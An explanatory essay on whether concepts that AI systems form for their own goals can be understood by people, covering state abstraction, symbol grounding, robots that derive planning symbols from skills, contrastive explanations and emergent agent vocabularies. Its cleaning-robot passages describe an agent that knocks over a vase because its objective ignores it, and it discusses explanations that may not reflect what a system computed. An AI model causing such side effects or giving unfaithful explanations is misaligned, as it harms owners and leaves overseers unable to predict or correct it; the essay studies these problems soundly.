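# When the Concepts AI Systems Form for Their Own Goals Must Be Understandable to Humans

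## What it means for a machine to have its own concepts

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns by acting has to treat some situations as alike. A robot's camera never produces exactly the same image twice, so the robot can use past experience only if it treats a new image as another case of the same kind. A concept is a grouping of situations that a system uses to predict or decide, whether or not the grouping has a name. A human concept is a grouping that people already use and can apply reliably, such as "chair" or "broken". Machine concepts may overlap with human ones or have no human counterpart. Often nobody needs to care which is the case, but this depends on who the person is and what they are trying to do.

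Researchers disagree about how much human and machine concepts differ. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take it as a premise that humans and machines form different concepts, and they expect that even apparent matches would differ on close inspection. They reject the view that the difference will shrink as developers train larger models on more data. They argue that superhuman systems will probably widen it, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what such systems do. This argument is more a forecast than a measurement. The view that concepts will converge looks strongest for systems that learn from human writing, because a system predicts that writing better if it learns the distinctions people draw. It looks weaker for systems that learn only from a reward signal, which can leave out most human distinctions.

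### Labels, legibility and goals

A label is a word or sign that stands for a concept, and a familiar label can stand for an unfamiliar concept. In 2017 researchers at the AI company OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues object that the name invites people to assume the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment, when the researchers had found only a machine concept that partly overlaps with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to explain networks from their internal workings, raises the same worry that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect the researcher's choices rather than the computation. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, gives a case where the mismatch has consequences. An image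 classifier that reliably separates wolves from huskies on a test set might be relying on snow in the background. Its label "wolf" would then stand for something closer to "snowy picture", and it would fail on a wolf in a meadow.

A concept is legible when a particular person understands it well enough for a particular purpose, so a grouping that is legible to the engineer who built the system may mean nothing to its user. Weller mentions testing understanding by asking people what the system would output for given inputs. Asking whether they feel satisfied is a poor substitute, because people can accept an explanation that tells them nothing. Weller cites an old experiment in which researchers tried to cut in line at a busy library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave the empty reason that they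 had to make copies.

Those who need to understand a machine's concepts often include an overseer, the person or body responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the system. An overseer usually starts from what the system is supposed to do, so we need to define what a machine's "own goals" are.

A system's "own goals" can mean its training objective, which is the quantity that training rewards, such as patches of dirt removed. They can also mean an assigned task, such as a user's request to clean the kitchen before six. A third sense is an aim the system acquired in training, a tendency that steers its behaviour even where nobody asked for it. For example, a robot trained only in rooms where the dirt lay near the door might end up heading for doors. "Objective" covers the first two senses and means whatever people train or instruct a system to achieve. Here, "its own goals" means the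 objective unless another sense is explicit.

Acquired aims are harder to establish, because an observer can describe almost any system as pursuing something. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes such descriptions from two stronger conditions. A system may interpret its own behaviour as goal-directed, and it may also shape its behaviour to fit that interpretation. The paper calls the goals "adopted" in the second case. It also proposes that an event has meaning for a system through its relation to the goals and capabilities the system recognises in itself. Having a concept requires much less, only a grouping that affects what the system does.

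### The cleaning robot and the vase

The theory of such groupings comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. A state abstraction is a rule that treats several states as one because they call for the same decision. Formally, it is a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), and the learner uses only φ(s). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Position across the hallway doesn't affect the best move, so the abstraction reduces N × M positions to M, one for each step along the hallway. A learner with fewer groups needs less experience to find a good way of acting.

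A hypothetical cleaning robot illustrates what such a rule can discard. The robot earns one point for each patch of dirt it removes, and pieces of a broken vase do not count as dirt. Its world has eight possible states, defined by whether its bin is full, whether the floor beneath it is dirty, and whether the owner's vase is intact. When the bin is full, the robot cannot pick anything up.

| Bin | Floor | Vase | Action that earns most | Group |
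|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Dirty | Intact | Empty the bin | A |
| Full | Dirty | Broken | Empty the bin | A |
| Full | Clean | Intact | Empty the bin | A |
| Full | Clean | Broken | Empty the bin | A |
| Has room | Dirty | Intact | Vacuum | B |
| Has room | Dirty | Broken | Vacuum | B |
| Has room | Clean | Intact | Drive on | C |
| Has room | Clean | Broken | Drive on | C |

If the robot sorts states by best action, it needs three groups, A, B and C. This grouping is perfect for the objective, because a robot that knows only a state's group can still pick the highest-earning action every time. But it is useless to an owner who cares about the vase, because each group includes both states where the vase is intact and states where it is broken.

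Other groupings work too. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight states into groups, and 60 of them never put together two states that call for different actions. The robot can use any of these 60 and clean flawlessly in exactly the same way, but only four of them always separate intact vases from broken ones. An observer who saw the robot's every move could not tell which of the 60 it was using, so success at the task is no evidence that the robot sorts the world as its owner does.

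A stricter rule for merging states would not force the robot to keep track of the vase. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* compares five rules for merging. The strictest merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. Three intermediate rules compare the long-run value of actions. The loosest, which produced groups A, B and C, requires only that the best action be the same. A robot that tracks its bin and the floor but ignores the vase satisfies even the strictest rule, because the vase affects neither the reward nor what happens next to the dirt and the bin. The rules differ in how much they preserve of the problem the designer wrote down, but that problem did not include the vase.

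The loosest rule can produce a grouping that is good enough to express the best behaviour but not good enough to learn it. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), which builds a method on this rule, shows this with a four-state example. The learner merges two later states that offer different rewards. Because it can't tell them apart, it doesn't learn to aim for the better one and takes a larger immediate reward instead. So "perfect for its objective" describes the finished behaviour, and a robot that started learning from groups like A, B and C might never reach that behaviour.

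The vase example comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who imagined in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest. The designer wanted something like "clean, within common sense" but wrote down only "clean". Penalising broken vases would fix this one case, but the robot could damage many other things, from electrical sockets to the walls, and listing them all may not be feasible.

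Simulations support this. In one room in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), an agent that follows only the specified reward walks straight over the vase, while two agents with a general penalty for side effects go round it. But in another test, the same two agents treat putting a battery into a toy train as a side effect to avoid, and let the train run down. A penalty on all change groups wanted changes with unwanted ones, and the owner does not share that grouping either. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real accident in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

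The eight-state illustration is a simplification, since modern systems rarely contain an explicit table of groups. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, state abstraction begins to merge with the study of the features those networks learn. A network may also retain information that its objective ignores, such as whether the vase is intact, even if none of its actions depend on it. Extracting such hidden knowledge is a separate problem. Other robots turn their groupings into explicit symbols for planning, which people can inspect. The eight states show what an objective permits, but finding out what a particular system has learned requires examining that system.

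### Sensors and symbols

A machine's sensors, like its objectives, can lead it to group things in unfamiliar ways. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued this in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without Representation". For AI programs of the time, a researcher would decide that a chair was something a person could sit or stand on, type in those facts, and leave the program to reason with them. Brooks argued that the researcher had already done the hard part, getting from raw sensation to "chair". He borrowed the biologists' term *Merkwelt*, the perceptual world of an animal, and argued that each kind of robot, with its own distinctly non-human sensors, would have one too. The categories people give a program come from introspection, and Brooks doubted that people even use these categories internally. He built robots that ran on direct links between sensing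 and acting, some with a ring of sonar sensors in place of eyes. A chair leg and a human shin may produce much the same reading in such a robot, an echo at a certain distance.

Critics took Brooks to be rejecting all internal representation. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he called that reading invalid. He objected to the traditional schemes and to explicit representations of goals, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Kirsh (1991) gave a more substantial reply in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*. Kirsh granted that a creature without concepts can cope with fairly sophisticated surroundings if its perception is tuned to the properties its task depends on, but held that there is a limit to how far such a creature can go. Part of the disagreement is over the word "concept", because in the broad sense a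 creature with perception tuned to its task already has some concepts. Whichever sense is used, part of Brooks's argument survives: a robot's sensors limit which groupings it can form, and people should not assume that those groupings match their own.

If a system's categories do not come from people, one may ask what connects its symbols to anything. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to a meaning. The dictionary is meaningful to a reader who already knows Chinese, but that meaning is "parasitic" on what is in the reader's head. Harnad proposed building up from the senses. The system would learn detectors for the features that reliably separate, say, horses from everything it might confuse with a horse,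 and the word "horse" would become the name of whatever the detector picks out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was targeting AI built from explicit symbols, whereas the philosopher John Searle aimed his related Chinese Room argument at neural networks as well. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), text has the same difficulty, since words are symbols too.

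A concept can be grounded without being legible to people. A detector ties a symbol to something in the world, but it doesn't ensure that people would have picked out the same thing. The cleaning robot's group A, for example, is fully grounded because a sensor in the bin triggers it, yet it takes no account of the vase.

### Four purposes and three questions

People want to understand a machine's concepts for different reasons, and what they need to understand depends on the reason. Weller lists eight kinds of transparency, sorted by audience and aim, including those for a user who wants to challenge a credit decision, a developer looking for a fault and an expert auditing a crash. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, lists applications of that research that include prediction, control and "microscope AI", which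 means studying a trained model to learn what it has picked up about the world. For present purposes, these reasons reduce to four: explaining a decision, predicting behaviour, intervening, and learning from the machine.

The cleaning robot shows how much they differ. Explaining why it stopped vacuuming is easy, since "the bin is full" is accurate and every owner understands it. Predicting whether it will behave differently once the vase is broken requires knowing which states it groups together. With groups A, B and C, it will not. Intervening is harder, because none of the robot's groups can represent the instruction "leave the vase alone", so somebody has to change its reward and give it a group that registers the vase. Learning from the machine is hardest for the person, who must become able to apply the machine's concept without its help, and nobody can learn anything about vases from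 this robot.

Any case of a machine with unfamiliar concepts raises three questions: who needs to understand the concepts, for which of the four purposes, and whether substitute evidence would be enough. Substitute evidence means grounds for trusting or correcting the system without understanding its concepts, such as tests, records of its actions or checks on a proof.

The person who receives an explanation is not always the one who benefits from it. Weller points out that a company may explain a recommendation mainly to get the customer to click through and buy. He also thinks it plausible that society will accept safety tests as a substitute for transparency in self-driving cars, as it does for aircraft autopilots, if accidents prove extremely rare. He sees transparency there as a means to safety, so pursuing it at the expense of safety could lead to deaths.

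That argument is persuasive where the harm is easy to name and count, as crashes are. It is less persuasive for the vase owner, who needs to predict what the robot will do and perhaps correct it. She could learn a lot about how it treats vases by watching it move among some cheap ones, but she would learn little about how it treats the power socket behind the sofa unless she had thought to include that in the trial too.

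## A robot that builds its own planning symbols, and a user who asks why

Some robots plan with explicit symbols, short statements such as "the door is closed" that a program can combine to predict the results of the robot's actions. Usually a designer writes these symbols, specifying, for instance, that the robot can open a door only when it is closed and unlocked, and then programs the robot to recognise those conditions in its camera images. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) describe a robot that instead starts with the actions it can perform and derives from them the symbols it needs for planning. Each symbol has an exact definition and a known reason for existing, so it is easier than usual to see where a machine's concepts come from and how they differ from a person's.

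### From motor skills to symbols

A motor skill is a program that moves the robot until some stopping condition holds. Its initiation set contains all the states in which it can run. The robot can check whether a skill can run in the current state, but it does not start with a list of all such states or a way to predict the state that will result. It learns both by running its skills many times and recording the state before and after each run.

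In this framework, a symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to the set. For example, "at table 13" names all the states in which the robot counts as being near that table. Each skill has two symbols, a precondition that names its initiation set and an effect that names its effect set. The effect set contains every state the robot could end up in after running the skill from anywhere in the initiation set. Both symbols are state abstractions because they group states that differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the skill.

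Suppose the cleaning robot has two skills, "return to dock" and "empty bin", and all that matters is its distance from the dock. Trials show that it can return from anywhere within 500 cm and that it always stops between 1 and 3 cm away. Emptying the bin works at any distance up to 4 cm. The robot is now somewhere between 100 and 300 cm from the dock. To find out whether it can return and then empty its bin, a planner makes two checks:

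1. Every possible starting point must lie in the first skill's initiation set. The range 100–300 lies inside 0–500, so the robot can return.
2. Every state in which the first skill might leave the robot must lie in the second skill's initiation set. The range 1–3 lies inside 0–4, so the robot can then empty its bin.

If worn wheels made the robot stop anywhere between 1 and 5 cm away, the second check would fail. The two ranges would still overlap, but a robot that stopped at 4.5 cm would be stuck. Konidaris and colleagues handle such cases with a second version of the theory, which replaces sets of states with probability distributions. If every stopping point between 1 and 5 cm were equally likely, the plan would have a 75% chance of working.

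Longer plans repeat the check at each step. Let Z₀ be the set of possible starting states and Zⱼ the set of states the robot might be in after j skills. A plan made of skills o₁ to oₙ is certain to run if and only if

Z₀ ⊆ I(o₁), Z₁ ⊆ I(o₂), …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ I(oₙ),

where I(o) is the initiation set of skill o and ⊆ means "lies inside". A planner can therefore judge any plan if it can represent each skill's precondition and compute where a skill leads from a given set of states. Because the condition is "if and only if", any other correct test has to draw the same distinctions, so these abilities are necessary as well as sufficient. An earlier conference paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, puts the result in terms of symbols: those that represent the preconditions and effects of an agent's actions are exactly what high-level planning needs.

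The method works only if the skills behave with some regularity. A skill that sent each state to an arbitrary other state would yield no useful symbols. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms from different starting points, so the method splits it into a separate skill for each door. Most skills change only part of the world, so the method has to record which part and treat the rest as unchanged.

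"Necessary" here means necessary for deciding whether a sequence of skills can run. Neither docking nor emptying the bin depends on the owner's vase, so the cleaning robot would get no symbol for it. This also limits what the owner can ask for. In the simplest version of the method, a planner can guarantee a goal only if the goal includes every state in some skill's effect set. The effect set of "return to dock" includes states where the vase is broken, so no plan could guarantee "docked, with the vase intact".

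### A bottle, a cupboard and a light switch

Konidaris and colleagues tried the method on Anathema Device, a wheeled robot with two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. When the light was on, it was too bright for the robot to see into the cupboard. An open cupboard door blocked the switch, and the robot needed both grippers free to open either container. The researchers wrote ten motor skills, such as opening the cooler and picking up the bottle. These skills interfered with each other because of the layout of the room and the robot's body, and the researchers did not program this interference in.

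The robot ran its skills 167 times, in an order that the researchers chose by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. Each state included a three-dimensional scan of the room, the robot's position and the angles of its arm joints, which software compressed into 30 numbers. The method used these data to produce 12 operators, which are rules for when a skill can run and what it changes. The operators outnumbered the skills because picking up and putting down each had one version for the cooler and another for the cupboard.

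The symbols in these rules had names like "symbol4". To find out what one stood for, the researchers drew 200 sample states from it and averaged them into a picture. Symbol4 showed the cupboard with its door closed, and symbol1 showed the robot standing in front of the cupboard. Both match human concepts well, but symbol3 is less straightforward. It showed the robot's arms in their stowed position. The arms returned there after every skill unless the robot was carrying something, so in the plans symbol3 served as "not holding anything". A person who says that is describing the hand and the object, but the robot's test checks only the position of its arms. If the bottle slipped out of a raised gripper, the arm position would still indicate that the robot was holding it.

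The robot had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The bottle could be only in the cupboard, the cooler or the gripper, so the planner's rules treated it as in the cupboard whenever it was in neither of the other two. This was enough for the task, but if someone carried the bottle out of the room, the planner would still treat it as in the cupboard. The pick-up skill would not run, because the robot has to detect a marker on the bottle first, but a person who asked the robot where the bottle was would get a wrong answer.

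With these symbols, a standard planning program took 5 milliseconds to find a plan for moving the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, and 4 milliseconds to find one for moving it back. In the first plan, Anathema opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the door, and only then went back for the bottle. The robot's limitations made each step necessary, but someone who did not know them would have found the behaviour odd.

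The robot also learned some things that were false. One of its operators included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, an error the researchers traced to the compression of the data. In a separate test in a video game, the agent learned when it could climb down the topmost ladder. A person would say "when standing at the top of the ladder", but the agent's precondition was little more than "high enough up", because it had never been anywhere else at that height. The rule did no harm in the game, since solid blocks filled the other high places. As with the wolf classifier that relied on snow, the agent's concept worked in every situation it had met but had different boundaries from the human one.

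### Who chooses the skills

People could interpret most of Anathema's symbols, probably because people had written its skills. A skill called "open cupboard" can run only when the cupboard is closed, so a symbol for a closed cupboard was bound to appear. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves around a room. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols like "at the left wall". If they instead make it follow the walls and stop at corners and doors, it needs symbols like "in the lower left corner" for the same room. The researchers write that motor skills play "a central role" in what an intelligent agent has to represent.

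Other work has relied less on people to specify the skills. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, proposed that an agent acquire skills, build symbols from them, use those symbols to pose a simpler problem, and then acquire new skills to solve it. Skills and symbols both become more abstract with each round. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connected the 2018 method to a robot architecture that discovers its own goals and learns skills for reaching them. Another problem was that the symbols did not carry over to new settings. *Learning Portable Representations* attributes this to the symbols being grounded in the task at hand.

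*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) starts with raw demonstrations of a task and no skills. It learns symbols that describe relations between objects and uses them to divide the task into parts, and neural networks then learn the movements for each part. The symbols therefore help determine the skills, which reverses the order in Anathema's case. People influence the result through the demonstrations. Researchers are still working on planning with symbols learned from interaction, as in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026).

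Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to remove the human influence almost entirely. His proposed architecture, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would create new concepts for as long as it runs. ("Option" is the technical term for a skill like Anathema's.) The abstract of his talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *The Oak Architecture*, describes a cycle of five steps. The agent constructs a new feature, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of the option's results, and plans with the model. A cleaning robot might, for example, form the feature "strong echo on the left", learn to drive until it gets one, discover that this usually leaves it beside a wall, and use that fact to plan its routes. According to notes on the talk by galtay, the agent would rank its features and set itself subtasks only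 for the highest-ranked, and only computing power would limit how abstract the features become.

OaK is a proposal, and its parts are at different stages of development. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and a colleague, Khurram Javed, have left the research firm Keen Technologies to found a laboratory named after OaK. Anathema's symbols were easy to interpret mainly because people had written its skills and given them names like "open cupboard". If OaK works as planned, nobody will have written its skills, so a person who wants to know what symbol 40,000 stands for will have no such names to start from.

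### The case for letting agents form their own concepts

One argument for doing this anyway comes from engineering. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sutton said that the world is too complex for engineers to supply the right abstractions in advance, so agents must discover them as they go. Konidaris and colleagues add that designers have little beyond intuition and introspection to guide their choice of symbols, much as Brooks complained. A designer can test a motor skill by running it, but has no comparable test for a set of symbols. Symbols derived from skills avoid this problem because the derivation guarantees that they are the right ones for planning with those skills.

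Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human concepts limit what AI can achieve. A system that learns from human ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters don't appreciate, and one that learns to reason from human examples may also inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same, with rewards based on measurable results such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam score.

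The history supports letting agents revise the concepts they inherit. It gives less support to the idea that people won't be able to understand the new concepts, since physicists managed to teach each new framework to their students. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems "harder to interpret", and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. They propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward, so that the system changes what it is trying to achieve if people show signs of concern. This relies on substitute evidence, since people judge the system only by its results. It suits harms that build up slowly and that people notice, but the owner of the vase can give feedback only after the vase has broken.

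A third argument, about meaning, comes from Botelho and colleagues, who want software agents to have "first-person meanings", their term for the goal-based kind described earlier. They claim to provide only "cold" meanings, which consist only of information, and not "phenomenal" ones, which an agent would feel. They describe an agent that starts with no concept of its goals or abilities and works them out by observing its own behaviour. It learns what each action requires and changes, which conditions must come before others, and what goals its behaviour seems to serve. It can then explain a past action by saying that it achieved a goal or a condition that a later action needed.

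These explanations resemble the planning robot's preconditions and effects, but the agent had much more help from its designers, who chose the vocabulary in which its sensors delivered statements such as "A is on B". The agent discovered for itself what mattered to it but described this in human terms, so an agent can have concerns of its own without having unfamiliar concepts. Anathema is closer to the opposite case, since it formed its own symbols but took its goals from people.

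The concepts a machine forms by itself can also turn out to be familiar. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent that could tell 27 objects apart only by number. It could choose among six experiments, such as hanging an object from a spring or moving it past a compass, and earned a reward for predicting the result. Mass, charge and size, which the agent never observed, determined every result. The aim was for the agent's internal structure to reflect these properties in a way that an outside observer could identify, and agents that had identified such variables did noticeably better on unfamiliar cases. However, the researchers had built a world governed by properties that people already have words for, and each experiment tested only one of them. The study therefore shows that an agent can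 find human concepts when exactly those concepts earn it rewards, but most robots will face less favourable conditions.

### "Why not do it my way?"

A person who watched Anathema open the cooler and drive off without the bottle might well ask why it did not just take the bottle. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, trace this kind of puzzlement to differences between the robot's model of the task and the observer's. In one of their examples a robot takes a roundabout route because its protruding arm might hit a wall, and an observer who has not thought about the arm sees only a bad route. (Robotics researchers often use "legible" in a narrower sense than the one used here, for a plan that makes clear which of several goals the robot is pursuing.)

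*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to answer such questions in the user's own terms. The user proposes an alternative plan, known as a foil, and the system tests it in its internal model. If the foil is at least as good as the system's plan, the system can adopt it. Otherwise, the foil either fails at some step or works less well than the system's plan, and the system has to explain which and why. The system may share no concepts with the user, so the user first lists concepts that seem relevant and gives examples of states where each one does and does not hold. The system uses these examples to train a classifier for each concept, a program that judges whether the concept applies to a given state.

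Sreedharan and colleagues worked with video games, but Anathema can illustrate the search. Suppose the user's plan is to open the cooler, take the bottle, drive to the cupboard and open it. The last step fails. The user's concepts are "at the cupboard", "gripper empty", "light off" and "cooler closed". The system proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the concepts that are false at the moment of failure: "gripper empty", "light off" and "cooler closed". The robot is at the cupboard, so that cannot be what is missing.
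2. It samples similar states in which the robot can open the cupboard.
3. It strikes out every concept that is false in any of those states. The robot can open the cupboard with the light on and the cooler open, so only "gripper empty" remains.
4. It tells the user that the robot could not open the cupboard because its gripper was not empty.

If step 3 removes every concept, the system reports that the user's list is incomplete.

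The system uses a different search to explain why the user's plan would cost more than its own. In a modified version of the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system's plan, with a total cost of 20, was to jump over a skull, and the user's was to attack it. For each step of the user's plan, the system looks for a small set of the user's concepts that guarantees a minimum cost, and it stops when these minimums add up to more than the cost of its own plan. The resulting explanation was that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

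Classifiers make mistakes and samples can mislead, so the system also calculates its confidence in an explanation. If a concept is a precondition, it must hold in every state where the action works. If it is not, it should hold in those states only as often as it does in general. Suppose the system starts at 50% confidence that a concept is a precondition, its classifiers are perfect, and the concept holds in all ten sampled states where the action works. If the concept holds in half of all states, the probability that it is a precondition rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5¹⁰), or 99.9%. If it holds in 95% of all states, the probability rises only to 1 / (1 + 0.95¹⁰), or 63%. In the tests, one correct explanation reached a confidence of only 0.511 because it relied on a very common concept, even though the system had eliminated every alternative after about 100 samples.

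Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failing foils in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on two variants of *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to target positions. For *Montezuma's Revenge* the researchers chose the concepts themselves, ten for each screen. For *Sokoban* they used concepts from graduate students who had tried the game, 18 for one variant and 32 for the other. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the search found the correct explanation every time. The conditions were idealized, since the researchers knew the right answer in advance and the lists contained a concept that could express it.

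They also ran studies with 100 students. Participants compared an explanation that named the missing precondition with a shorter message that only pointed out the failed action, and 19 of 20 found the longer one more useful. For explanations of cost, 16 of 20 did. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5, so many still felt something was missing.

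In another study, participants played *Sokoban* themselves, in a version that required turning on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they broke this rule, 23 of them saw an explanation in words and 25 saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas an AI agent would focus on. The highlighted areas always included the switch. The group that saw words finished in an average of 44 seconds and 36 steps, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the group that saw maps. The researchers had discarded another 12 responses because the participants did not report looking at the explanation. This is good evidence that people learn a rule faster from words they know than from a highlighted picture, but the study did not test whether they could predict what an AI agent would do or notice when it was wrong.

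### Human symbols at the interface

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) generalises this approach into a view of how people and machines should communicate. People could learn the machine's internal representations, but Kambhampati and colleagues call this "a rather poor way for us to design *our* future". People could exchange raw data with the machine, such as videos and recorded movements, but would find this exhausting for any complicated task. Or the machine could keep whatever representations work best for it and communicate in symbols that people already use. Kambhampati and colleagues argue for including this third channel, and they do not mind if the machine's internal workings remain incomprehensible.

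They expect that concepts a system forms for its own efficiency will rarely match human ones, and they cite the symbols from the 2018 robot work as an example of ones that "may not make sense to humans". The bottle experiment only partly supports this. Most of Anathema's symbols did make sense once the researchers had turned them into pictures, but doing so took specialists with full access to the data and to skills that people had written. Someone who uses a robot at home has none of these advantages, and would seem clearly better served by an interface in familiar words than by a set of averaged scans.

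People can also use the same interface to give the system instructions. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a system called EXPAND, in which a person training an agent names the objects that matter and software marks them in the agent's image. The agent still learns from pixels and forms its own representations, but it gets advice in human terms. This could help the owner of the vase. The robot's planning symbols do not include the vase, but a classifier for "vase intact", trained on the owner's examples, could check each plan before the robot carries it out. This would work only if the robot's data still contained the vase, which might not be true if the robot had compressed a whole room into 30 numbers.

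### When the explanation does not match the computation

Such explanations may be stories for the user's benefit that leave out what the system actually computed. Sreedharan and colleagues call this problem "fidelity" and treat it as a critical challenge for any explanation produced after the fact. How serious it is depends on the question. If the user asks, "What is wrong with my plan?", the answer is that the robot cannot open the cupboard with a full gripper. This is a claim about the task, so it is true or false regardless of how the planner works, and the user can check it by trying.

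"Why did you choose your plan?" is a question about the system, and the objection is stronger here. A planner with a bug might pick a strange plan and still explain correctly why the user's alternative fails. That explanation may satisfy a user who wants to contest a rejected plan, but a developer looking for the bug, or an overseer who needs to predict what the system will do in a new building, would learn very little from it.

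The explanation can also be wrong about the task. The concepts come from the user, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that it would be easy to generate explanations that feed the user's "confirmation biases". For example, a user might already suspect that the light is the problem. If the light happened to be off in every sampled state where the robot could open the cupboard, the search would not rule out "light off", and the user would hear what they expected. The confidence estimate partly guards against this, but in the experiments it relied on the simplifying assumption that the concepts were independent of one another. It would therefore be least reliable when two conditions usually occur together, which is also when people are most likely to confuse them.

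An explanation that matches the system's model perfectly will repeat the model's mistakes. Anathema's model contained a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, so a faithful explanation might have included this. A user who believed it would be worse off, but a developer would see at once that something was wrong. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they had worked out what the symbols in that rule stood for. So understanding the internal concepts has some value, at least for the people who maintain the system, and an interface designed only for users might not provide that understanding.

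### When the user has no word for the reason

The other objection is that the user's vocabulary may lack the concept that the explanation needs. The search partly addresses this by reporting that the list is incomplete, rather than inventing a reason, when it has eliminated every concept on it. But if any concept survives, there is no such report. Suppose the cupboard door jams in damp weather and the user's list includes "raining" but not "damp". If all the sampled successes were on dry days, "not raining" would survive as the explanation, even though the door could also jam on a foggy morning without rain. Kambhampati and colleagues see a similar risk when a system interprets what a person wants, since it may settle on a reading that uses only the concepts it already has, without detecting that it needs another. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about its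 interpretation.

When the system does detect a gap, it could help the user fill it by highlighting the part of the scene that seems to matter, such as the swollen edge of the door, and asking what the user would call it. This works if the user has a suitable concept and merely forgot to list it, but fails when no human concept fits, which Kambhampati and colleagues expect to happen with systems that outperform people. They suggest that the system should then teach the user its concept, as tutoring software does.

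An architecture like OaK would make such gaps more frequent. Anathema's 12 operators stayed the same after it learned them, so a user could in principle have set up one shared list of words and kept using it. An agent that keeps building new features would keep gaining new reasons for its plans, so a list that covered its reasons in the first week might cover far fewer of them a year later.

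## How robots and software agents agree on names

A robot that explains its plans to a person can borrow that person's words, but robots that only have to coordinate with each other can develop their own vocabulary. They do this by settling on conventions, or shared usages, through repeated interaction. Two agents can use the same word for different concepts, so learning a group's words is only part of learning how its members categorize things.

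### The Talking Heads

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a project in which software agents used a pair of cameras to look at coloured shapes on a white board and talked about them. Visitors to an exhibition in Antwerp could watch this in the summer of 1999. The agents travelled over the internet between Antwerp, Brussels and Paris and took turns controlling the cameras. They started with no words or categories. The programmers gave them a supply of syllables, software that reduced each shape to a few numbers between 0 and 1, such as its height on the board, and a procedure for dividing those numbers into categories.

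The agents played a guessing game in pairs:

1. The speaker picks one of the shapes that both agents can see.
2. It looks for a category that fits this shape and none of the others. If it has no such category, it can create one by cutting a range of numbers in half, for example into "left" and "right".
3. It utters its word for the category, or invents one.
4. The hearer applies the category it associates with that word and points its camera at the shape that fits.
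5. If the hearer is right, both agents raise the score of the link they used between word and category. If not, the speaker lowers its score and points to the correct shape, and the hearer guesses what the word might have meant.

Suppose the board shows a triangle at the lower left and a rectangle at the upper right. The speaker says "lu", meaning "lower". The hearer doesn't know the word, sees the speaker point to the triangle, and stores "lu" as "left". The two agents will now succeed every time they use "lu" for this scene. They will fail only when the difference in meaning matters, as when the board shows two shapes on the left, one above the other. If the low shapes are always on the left, the agents will never discover the difference. Steels compares this to a colour-blind driver who stops when the top light is lit.

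Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that agents share concepts. In one run, ten agents learned to tell objects apart almost perfectly, but their agreement on how to categorise the same objects reached only about 75%. Steels saw no reason to expect full agreement, since several categories often work equally well.

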